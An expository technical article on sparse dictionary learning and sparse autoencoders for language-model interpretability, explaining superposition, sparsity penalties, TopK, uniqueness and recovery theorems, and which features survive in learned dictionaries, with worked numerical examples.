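# Sparse dictionary learning and which features it preserves in neural network activations

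## Sparse dictionaries and what it means to preserve a feature

Sparse dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors and learns a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that a weighted sum of only a few directions comes close to any vector in the collection. Since 2023, researchers have applied it widely to the activations of language models, hoping that each learned direction will represent something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. In practice, some properties of the text get their own direction, some are captured only by a mixture of other directions, and some are lost.

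### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called the activation, x. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, x has 768 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in x, such as the token being part of a DNA sequence or the sentence being about a dog.

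In some layers each entry of x is the output of one artificial neuron, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than x has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were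 mostly zero, it stored more than two of them, at angles other than 90 degrees.

Superposition makes features interfere with each other. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A network can filter out a false reading this small with a negative bias and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If several features are active at once, the false readings add up and the filter stops working. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

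### The dictionary and its loss

If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to work backwards from the activations to the directions. A dictionary approximates each activation as

x ≈ Wz + b.

The columns of the matrix W are the atoms, b is a constant vector, and z is the code. Each entry of z is called a latent and is the coefficient of the matching atom in the sum. The number of latents, called the dictionary width, is normally larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run and 131,072 in their largest.

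With so many atoms available, a single x has endless exact codes. Sparsity is what chooses among them. The standard objective, averaged over all activations in the training set, is

‖x − Wz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. On the right, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and the sparsity penalty λ sets its weight. Usually, latents are zero or positive and every atom has length one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains that without a fixed length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and enlarging W to match.

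The penalty also affects where the atoms point. A single atom pointing in the same direction as an activation of length 1 reconstructs it exactly with a latent of 1. Two perpendicular atoms, each 45 degrees from the activation, also reconstruct it exactly, but they need two latents of about 0.71, which makes the penalty 1.41 times as large. The squared error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty favours atoms that point in directions where the data often lie.

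Finding the best z for each activation separately is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder that computes the code in one pass,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and a linear decoder that returns the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b. Training adjusts both together on the loss above. One pass will not always find the best code, so an SAE can miss a feature that an exact search over the same atoms would have used. Bricken and colleagues accepted this weakness on purpose. Their encoder could cope with eight billion activations, and they worried that a stronger method might dig out features that the network itself has no means of reading.

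TopK is the main alternative to the penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the K largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero. This removes the penalty from the loss and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. They also note the drawback that TopK assigns every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

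The idea is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a sparse code on natural images and obtained elements resembling the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex, each localised and tuned to one orientation. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied the case relevant to superposition, where the elements outnumber the dimensions of the input and overlap. The toy models of 2022 gave a reason to expect this case inside neural networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested sparse dictionary learning on a one-layer language model, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested it on the deeper Pythia models. Both groups reported latents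 that were easier to interpret than neurons.

### What the penalty does to one latent

Suppose that the atoms are all at right angles to one another, and leave b aside. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each latent, and one can study a latent alone. Let a be the amount of its atom present in x. The best value z minimises

(z − a)² + λ|z|.

For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − a) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. That point is positive only if a exceeds λ/2. For negative z, the slope is zero at z = a + λ/2, which is negative only if a is below −λ/2. When a is between these limits, neither solution exists and the minimum is at z = 0. So the minimiser has size max(|a| − λ/2, 0) and the sign of a. Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding. (If latents cannot be negative, a negative a gives zero.) Dorrell writes 2λ in the loss where Gao and colleagues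 write λ, so Dorrell's threshold is λ instead of λ/2.

When λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. A coordinate with a = 1 shrinks to z = 0.75, which gives a total loss of 0.4375 (0.0625 from error and 0.375 from the penalty), whereas the accurate value z = 1 would give 0.5. A coordinate with a = 0.2 becomes zero, which gives a loss of 0.04 from error, whereas the accurate value z = 0.2 would give 0.1 from the penalty. How often a feature occurs does not enter the formula, because the formula takes the atoms as given. Frequency matters earlier, when training determines the atoms.

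Real atoms overlap, so the exact threshold holds only roughly in a trained SAE, but the shrinkage is clear. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, held fixed which latents were active on each input, and adjusted the values of those latents for the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the penalty, the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. However, TopK still erases a weak coordinate when the same input contains at least K stronger ones. With K = 1, it would keep the coordinate of 1 at full strength and drop the 0.2, and with K = 2 it would keep both.

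### Dogs, breeds and three meanings of "preserved"

What this does to a whole concept depends on how the concept sits in the activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a simple model for one category. Theirs was text that contains reasoning, but dogs are easier to picture. Each activation in the category is

x = a·v₁ + b·g.

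Here v₁ is the shared direction, which nearly every dog activation contains at similar strength a, and b is now a number rather than the dictionary's constant vector. The vector g is the within-category variation, which covers whatever distinguishes one mention of a dog from another, such as breed, age or the surrounding sentence. It lies in k − 1 further directions, all at right angles to v₁, and Ma and colleagues draw it from a Gaussian whose average squared length is 1 regardless of k. Averaged over many dogs, g cancels and a·v₁ remains.

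If the network represents breeds, each breed has its own typical offset from the average dog. The labrador offset recurs whenever a labrador comes up, so a dictionary can give it an atom. The Gaussian is a smooth cloud with no breeds in it, so it has no recurring offsets for a dictionary to capture. Much of the argument over what SAEs preserve depends on which picture is closer to real activations.

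Preserving the feature "labrador" in a dictionary could mean three things. The information could survive in the reconstruction, so that someone given only x̂ could still tell labradors from other dogs. The feature could have its own latent, which fires on labradors and little else. Or that latent could be reproducible, so that training again from another random seed produces nearly the same atom. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count an atom as reproduced if the new dictionary contains one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of no more than about 46 degrees). Across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

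If a feature has its own latent, the reconstruction preserves at least the feature's presence, because the decoder adds that latent's atom to the sum. But a feature can also be preserved without its own latent. For example, a dictionary with no labrador latent might have latents for large dogs, short coats and retrievers that together identify labradors very well. A retrained dictionary might instead have latents for gun dogs, yellow coats and family pets. Both would preserve the information about labradors, even though neither has a labrador latent and their latents differ.

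Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with K = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing an atom at every point of the space, but it would reveal no structure. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) found a less extreme failure in SAEs trained on synthetic data built from known atoms. In 200 fits, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none recovered the full dictionary, and only a small fraction of the learned atoms matched true ones.

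Trained language models give milder examples. The main Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues found does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. Anyone who looked only at the main latent would conclude that the network had briefly stopped representing the script. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes more generally that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent. The main Arabic latent does well on reappearance, because a dictionary trained on a second model with a different random seed contained a latent whose activity correlated with it at 0.91.

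Information can also persist across runs when the individual latents that carry it do not. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the atoms that fail to reappear still span much the same subspace from one run to the next, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Even a latent with a clear meaning may fail to reappear. The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among latents that nearly always reappear, but some that almost never reappear scored perfectly too.

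Conversely, recurrence by itself does not validate what a latent means, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. For example, a latent that seems to represent labradors might return in every run but respond only to the word "labrador", missing each passage that describes the dog without naming it.

Settings that improve a dictionary's reconstruction can also make it less consistent across training seeds, so choosing by reconstruction alone can favor latents that are less likely to reappear in another run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that raising K from 32 to 128 in TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 Small increased R², the share of variance that the reconstruction captures, from 0.89 to 0.94, but reduced the consistency between dictionaries from different seeds from 0.83 to 0.71. A ReLU SAE with about as many active latents (134) as the K = 128 dictionary had a lower R² of 0.91 but a higher consistency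 of 0.87.

### Three views of what survives

Theorists have given three answers to which features a sparse dictionary preserves. One is that it recovers each sufficiently sparse feature as a separate atom, provided that the features' directions meet certain conditions. Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty keeps a category's shared direction and suppresses variation spread thinly over many others, since a difference of length 1 divided evenly among 25 directions leaves only 0.2 on each. Dorrell's analysis suggests that a wider dictionary divides the variation within a category among more and more latents, until each breed of dog has its own latent but "dog" may not.

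## The view that sufficiently sparse features are recovered

If a network builds each activation from a few feature directions, the activations may be enough to determine those directions. If they are, any method that reproduces the activations with sparse enough codes must have found the network's own features, regardless of the method's architecture or training. This is the best argument for trusting a dictionary, and the mathematics behind it predates the use of SAEs on language models.

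### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose the dictionary W is known and, leaving out the constant b, an activation x equals Wz exactly for some code z with at most m active atoms. Another code z′ with at most m active atoms gives the same x only if W(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, so a second code requires a set of at most 2m linearly dependent atoms, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of W is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark exceeds 2m, z is the only code with at most m active atoms that gives x.

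The five evenly spaced directions that Elhage and colleagues found in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two of them are independent and any three vectors in a plane are dependent. A code with one active feature is therefore unique, but a code with two need not be. In d dimensions the spark can be at most d + 1, and random directions almost always reach that maximum. With a dictionary that reaches it for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, codes with up to 384 active atoms would be unique.

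Computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so researchers use substitutes that are easier to check. One is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. Suppose that q atoms of length one are dependent, and write the one with the largest coefficient as a weighted sum of the other q − 1, so that no weight exceeds 1 in size. The inner product of that atom with itself is 1, while its inner product with the weighted sum is at most (q − 1)μ. It follows that q is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is then at least 1 + 1/μ too, and a code is unique whenever

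m < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

With μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, which allows five active atoms. (Wang and colleagues give the looser condition μ(m − 1) < 1, but this only keeps any m atoms independent, and uniqueness needs any 2m to be.)

### When the activations determine the dictionary

In practice nobody knows the dictionary beforehand. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer gave conditions under which the samples determine both the dictionary and the codes. The order of the atoms and the trade-off between an atom's length and the size of its latent always remain ambiguous, but this is harmless. If the true dictionary meets the earlier condition of a spark above 2m and the samples are varied enough, any dictionary of the same width that reproduces every sample with at most m active atoms is the true one, apart from these ambiguities.

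The proof is short when m = 1, meaning that each sample contains one feature. If every feature appears in at least one sample, any other dictionary that codes each sample with a single atom must have an atom parallel to each true atom. None of its atoms can be parallel to two true atoms, because those two would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. Since the two dictionaries have the same width, their atoms match one to one.

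When each input has two features, the variety of combinations matters. Samples that mix only "dog" and "indoors" fill a plane, and any two different directions in that plane reproduce them equally well. But if "dog" also occurs with "running", those samples fill a second plane, which meets the first only along the direction for "dog".

Hillar and Sommer's guarantees require samples from every possible combination of m atoms. With random coefficients, m + 1 samples from each combination are enough. A dictionary of 10 atoms with two active has 45 combinations and needs 135 samples. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, a modest size for a language-model SAE, the number is about 10⁹⁸, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion activations. The theorem doesn't show that this many samples are necessary, so far fewer may be enough in practice. But no quantity of data can separate two features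 that always occur together in varying amounts.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the same result for unlimited data, again assuming that every combination can occur. It also points out that the ordinary SAE model, which limits the number of active latents but not the spark, lacks this guarantee.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that illustrates uniqueness, in which sparse coding was applied to image patches of 16 by 16 pixels after a random projection had halved the number of dimensions. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating their latents with the original patches recovered the localised, oriented elements that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Sparse coding had undone the random projection without being given it, which is close to what an SAE must do with superposition.

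### What an SAE computes when features are rare

These theorems are about dictionaries and codes, and don't establish whether an SAE would find them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the SAE itself in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In their model an activation is x = Af, where f lists the strengths of the true features and the columns of A are their directions. The strengths are non-negative and independent, every feature fires with the same frequency p, and there are more features than dimensions. The SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty, and it uses one matrix W for both encoding and decoding. Its code is z = ReLU(Wᵀx) and its reconstruction is Wz.

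Their closed-form solution is W = A, up to the order of the atoms and some unused latents. They state it for features that share dimensions as opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements seen in toy models of superposition. The code is then ReLU(AᵀAf), so each latent combines the strength of its own feature with positive or negative contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with it.

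The formula is correct for opposite pairs, because the reconstruction is perfect, but it is only an approximation for triangles. If two of a triangle's three features are active at strength 1, each of their latents is 0.5 and the reconstruction is half as long as the activation. If such inputs occur, slightly longer atoms would lower the average loss, so W = A is not the minimum. In their proof, Cui and colleagues check that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which does not establish a minimum.

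The formula works when features are so rare that nearly every non-empty input contains just one. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength c, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Then x = c·aᵢ, so latent i equals c(aᵢ·aᵢ) = c, and any other latent j equals ReLU(c(aⱼ·aᵢ)) = 0. The code therefore matches the feature activations exactly. As p approaches zero, so does the share of the loss from inputs with two or more active features, and Cui and colleagues conclude that W = A is optimal. They also argue that it is the only optimum, apart from reordering, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features.

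The theorem states that the true features, x, are recovered "for arbitrary x", but the same paper contains a counterexample. One feature has a dimension to itself, and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), because the last two mostly cancel. The SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, which was the weakest, and the third is missing. If the features were rarer, this input would occur less often, but its code would be the same.

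No encoder could recover the missing information from the activation x, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same x. In another of their examples, the activation still contains evidence of the second feature, but the one-pass encoder discards it. Three directions form a triangle, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the code (0.3, 0, 0). Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so the activation is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. An exact search over the same atoms could find the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) and reconstruct x perfectly.

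The one-feature regime is far sparser than ordinary sparsity. With 1,000 features that are each active 1% of the time, an input contains 10 of them on average, and fewer than one input in 2,000 contains exactly one. For 95% of non-empty inputs to contain a single feature, each feature would have to fire on only about one input in 10,000, which would leave about 90% of inputs with no features.

The condition on inner products is also strict, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. The synthetic test by Cui and colleagues uses 200 features in 20 dimensions, so it cannot satisfy the condition. The average number of true features that activated the same latent still fell as the features became sparser, so the trend extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. TopK with K = 1 does not need the condition. If only one feature is active,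 with strength c, its own latent has the value c before selection and every other latent has a lower value, so TopK keeps the correct one.

### Whether training gets there

A dictionary that minimises the loss is of little use if training does not find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves that a training algorithm can recover the features. The proof assumes that each activation is a random mixture of at most s features with non-negative coefficients. Several features can be active together, as when an activation combines "muddy footprint" and "broken window" before the word "burglary".

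Chen and colleagues' algorithm, bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely without going dead (never firing at all). The bias filters out weak overlaps, as in the toy models. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model and some further conditions hold. Their analysis also uses a wide SAE to ensure a good starting point. Compared with Cui and colleagues' result, the guarantee allows more than one active feature per input but applies only to SAEs trained with this algorithm.

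They then applied a modified version to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. This version did as well as TopK on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and its features were more consistent across runs. Nobody knows the model's true features, so the experiment could not test recovery directly.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reached less encouraging conclusions about ordinary training. It assumes independent, non-negative features whose directions have unit length and overlap only slightly, and again takes the limit of extreme sparsity. The loss then reduces to one term per feature, the error when that feature occurs alone. This simplified loss is piecewise biconvex, which means it is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long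 as each feature keeps activating the same latents. Such a loss can still have local minima that are not global when the encoder and decoder vary together.

Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. One latent fires with value 1 on both features and has the atom (0.5, 0.5), while the other never fires. Both features are therefore reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), for a total squared error of 1, although two latents could reconstruct them perfectly. Changing the atom alone cannot lower the error, and neither can a small change to the encoder alone. The latent that never fires gets no training signal because it has no effect on the reconstruction.

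They call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that such a minimum exists for every way an encoder can divide the features among latents so that at least one latent gets more than one feature. The proof does not show how often training stops at one. Restarting dead latents can help training escape, and when Tang and colleagues did this with an SAE of 131,072 latents on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE reached a lower loss.

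As in the synthetic fits described earlier, good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. Tang and colleagues show an SAE that reconstructs four known features almost perfectly, though its learned directions match none of them. The reason is easier to see with the two perpendicular features. An SAE with four atoms, pointing both ways along both diagonals, can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with its ReLU code, yet none of its atoms is a feature. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not exclude this solution, because their guarantee applies only to a rival dictionary that is as sparse as the true one and has no more atoms. This SAE uses two latents for an input that needs only one, and has twice as many atoms as the true dictionary.

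The activation rule made a large difference in tests with known features. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active about 1% of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features. An average input contained about ten features, so recovery can work well outside the regime that the proofs cover. An SAE with ReLU and a sparsity penalty recovered none, but this is weak evidence against penalties in general because that SAE was hardly sparse, with 2,787 latents active on an average input. Adding a penalty that pulled some latents towards features known in advance raised the TopK SAE's recovery to 87.6%.

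Wang and colleagues obtained much poorer recovery in a smaller problem with 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, five of them active per sample and some far more common than others. Random atoms almost always satisfy the spark condition, but the atoms learned by an ordinary TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. Their variant, which randomly drops later latents during training to give the latents a fixed order, reached 0.81 and had a lower reconstruction error (0.007 against 0.026). The same kind of network could therefore reach a better solution than the one ordinary training found.

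### Whether real dictionaries are incoherent enough

The coherence condition cannot certify most SAEs, however well their atoms are arranged. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, gives the lowest coherence that N atoms in d dimensions can have, known as the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))).

A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a mutual coherence of at least about 0.033, so the coherence bound can guarantee unique codes for at most 15 active atoms. SAEs of this size often use 32 or more.

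Trained dictionaries do worse than the bound. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points to evidence that SAEs with non-negative latents often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because one latent cannot represent both directions. One such pair brings μ close to 1, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom.

This is a harsh standard, since μ depends on the worst pair of atoms even if the two never compete on the same input. Nelson and colleagues replace it with a form of the restricted isometry property, which requires a dictionary to roughly preserve the length of sparse codes:

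(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The classical property must hold for every sparse z, while theirs only has to hold for codes built from the combined set of latents active on two actual inputs. To estimate how far a dictionary is from satisfying it, they take the 80 latents with the largest values on an input and, for each one's atom, add up its squared cosine similarities with the other 79 atoms.

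For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the average sum was 0.183. That corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.05 between two atoms, compared with 0.036 for random directions in 768 dimensions. So the atoms that compete on real inputs are mostly close to perpendicular, although a few could still be near-duplicates.

### What an activation rule allows a latent to isolate

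Incoherent atoms help only if the encoder can produce the right code for them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the activation rule determines which concepts a latent can isolate. A ReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, which also sets values below a threshold to zero. A TopK latent fires only when its value is among the K largest, which lets it separate concepts by angle. But TopK keeps the same number of latents active for every input, so it is a poor fit when one concept varies along a single direction and another along fifty.

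One test used clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Some clusters were too close to the origin for a straight line to separate them from the rest. The score was F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one.

Another test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's number of directions. Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between x and a stored point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. On activations from the image model DINOv2, it had perfect detectors for a few of ten object classes, including tench and French horn.

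The recovery theorems are about features that are directions and add together, whereas Hindupur and colleagues studied clusters that exclude one another, a limitation they acknowledge. A cluster near the origin could be a weaker mixture of the same directions that make up the other clusters. An SAE might then recover every direction correctly and still have no latent for that cluster. The experiments are therefore better evidence about finding human categories than about recovering additive features. They do show that two SAEs with similar reconstruction error can isolate different categories.

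### Identifiable SAEs

In reply to several of these objections, Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are certain to give almost the same dictionary and codes. Near identifiability doesn't guarantee that the SAE recovers the network's features, since two runs could agree on the wrong answer, but an SAE without it cannot recover them reliably.

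Nelson and colleagues prove that even a stable dictionary can allow two encoders to reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They also show that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct almost perfectly, both satisfy the relaxed isometry condition, and the active latents are varied enough. This last condition, which resembles Hillar and Sommer's, requires that any latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and that any two latents sometimes occur on separate inputs that share none.

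They made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. First, they allowed latents to take negative values, so that one atom could represent both a direction and its opposite. Then they added a penalty on overlap between atoms likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the single-pass encoder with a five-step one. It starts from an empty code and recomputes the code at each step from x and the previous code, so that latents already active can correct the others.

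The table gives the results on synthetic data, built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per input. "Error" is the squared reconstruction error. "Agreement" is the number of latents active in both of two training runs for a given input, divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
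|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| With signed latents | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| With signed latents and overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the encoder was the main obstacle. Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries from the SAEs with signed latents unchanged but computed new codes by orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that picks atoms one at a time. Agreement rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The five-step encoder then removed nearly all the remaining error and disagreement. The plain TopK SAE was at a disadvantage here because the synthetic features could take negative values, which its latents could not.

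On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again gave the lowest error, but also the lowest agreement. DINOv2 showed the same pattern. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Alternatively, real activations may not be sums of 40 directions out of 4,096, in which case a more powerful encoder could produce any of many almost equally good codes. The error of 0.148 is about 15% of an activation's squared length, while their theorem guarantees full agreement between two runs only as the error approaches zero. The changes also barely affected how well the latents detected known concepts in Pythia-160M, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four SAEs.

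## The view that shared directions survive and spread-out variation is lost

The recovery theorems assume that a few directions account for each activation. Ma and colleagues consider a category whose examples differ along many directions at once. In their model, a sparse code keeps what the examples share and loses most of their differences, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent both.

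### The model and its dictionary

As before, an activation in the category is

x = a·v₁ + b·g.

The variation g has k − 1 coordinates, one for each of the directions v₂ to v_k. They are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1), so b sets the total amount of variation and k sets how many directions it is spread across.

For reasoning text, Ma and colleagues interpret v₁ as a recurring word such as "wait", and g as differences in phrasing, rhetorical structure and how the writer divides the argument into steps. The mathematics would be the same if v₁ represented the concept of reasoning itself. So even if the model is right about which part survives, it doesn't show whether that part is superficial.

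The dictionary consists of k atoms, the directions v₁ to v_k, which have length one and are at right angles to each other. Latents can be negative. Without a penalty, each latent would equal the matching coordinate of x and the reconstruction would be perfect. The model excludes missing atoms, a weak encoder and failed training, so any loss comes from the penalty. It also excludes feature absorption, in which a narrow latent fires instead of a broader one on some inputs where the broader one should fire.

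### What the penalty does to each part

The penalty for representing spread-out variation is large. With λ = 0.5, representing a shared component of length 1 exactly adds a penalty of 0.5, while leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error. If a variation of length 1 is spread over 64 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.125 in size, and their absolute values add up to about 6.4. Representing it exactly adds a penalty of about 3.2, while leaving it out still adds only 1 to the squared error.

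The best code lies between these extremes, and because the atoms are perpendicular, it can be found one coordinate at a time. Soft-thresholding shrinks each coordinate by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ/2. The shared coordinate always equals a, so its latent is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2.

Each coordinate of the variation has a standard deviation of σ = b/√(k − 1). As k grows, σ shrinks but the threshold stays at λ/2. The ratio of the threshold to the standard deviation is

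u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

At u = 2, a coordinate produces an active latent only if it lies more than two standard deviations from zero, and fewer than 5% of coordinates do.

Ma and colleagues measure what survives by its energy, meaning the average squared length of the code for the variation. Dividing by b², the energy of the variation itself, gives the retained share. All the coordinates have the same distribution, so it is enough to study one of them in units of its standard deviation. With φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability,

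retained share = 2 ∫ (s − u)² φ(s) ds, with s running from u to infinity.

The factor 2 accounts for negative coordinates. Expanding the square leaves three integrals over the same range. The integral of s²φ(s) is uφ(u) + 1 − Φ(u), that of sφ(s) is φ(u), and that of φ(s) is 1 − Φ(u). Adding them with their coefficients gives

retained share = 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)].

The theorem simplifies this with the standard inequality 1 − Φ(u) ≤ φ(u)/u, which gives an upper bound of 2φ(u)/u on the retained share. Since φ(u) is proportional to e^(−u²/2) and u² is proportional to k − 1, the bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, if λ/b stays fixed.

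The paper gives no numerical example, so this one applies its formulas with a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.25. The shared direction gets a latent of 0.75 and keeps 56% of its energy for any k. The table shows what happens to the variation. The last column, which is not in the paper's analysis, gives the share that would remain if coordinates above the threshold kept their full value, as they do under JumpReLU.

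| Directions of variation (k − 1) | u | Active variation latents, on average | Energy retained | Theorem's upper bound | Energy retained without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5.1 | 15% | 48% | 80% |
| 64 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.2% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The upper bound follows the right trend but is several times too high, and it exceeds 100% when u is below about 0.65. The exact formula has neither problem.

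The last column separates two effects that the energy measure combines. With 16 directions, the coordinates that pass the threshold hold 80% of the variation's energy, and most of the loss comes from shrinking them, so correcting the shrinkage could recover much of it. With 144 directions, nearly all the energy is in coordinates that the threshold sets to zero, so rescaling the active latents could not recover it.

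Energy is also a harsher measure than reconstruction error. The shared direction keeps only 56% of its energy, but its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the code accounts for 94% of that direction. The paper does not calculate the same measure for the variation, but it comes to 48%, 7.9% and 0.5% in the three cases. The shared direction is still better preserved than the variation, but with 16 directions the reconstruction contains a good deal of information about how one dog differs from another.

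Most SAEs do not allow negative latents, so if each direction had only one atom, half of the retained variation would also be lost, leaving about 7.5% with 16 directions. A second atom pointing the opposite way would restore that half. Nelson and colleagues noted that trained SAEs often learn such pairs.

### The result for TopK

TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a coordinate survives depends on the others. (Capital K is the number of latents kept, and lower-case k is still the number of directions.) Ma and colleagues prove that TopK keeps the shared direction at its full strength a whenever a² is at least as large as the K-th largest squared coordinate of the variation. The probability that it fails to do so is at most

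2(k − 1) exp(−a²/(2σ²)).

With a = b = 1, this is about 1% for 16 directions and about two in a trillion for 64. Spreading the variation across more directions makes the shared direction less likely to be lost, because each competing coordinate gets smaller.

For the variation, they prove that the retained share is at most

(K/(k − 1)) · (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof treats all K surviving coordinates as if each were as large as the largest one, and then bounds the average square of that largest coordinate. The result is of order K log k / k, so if K stays fixed while k grows, the retained share goes to zero.

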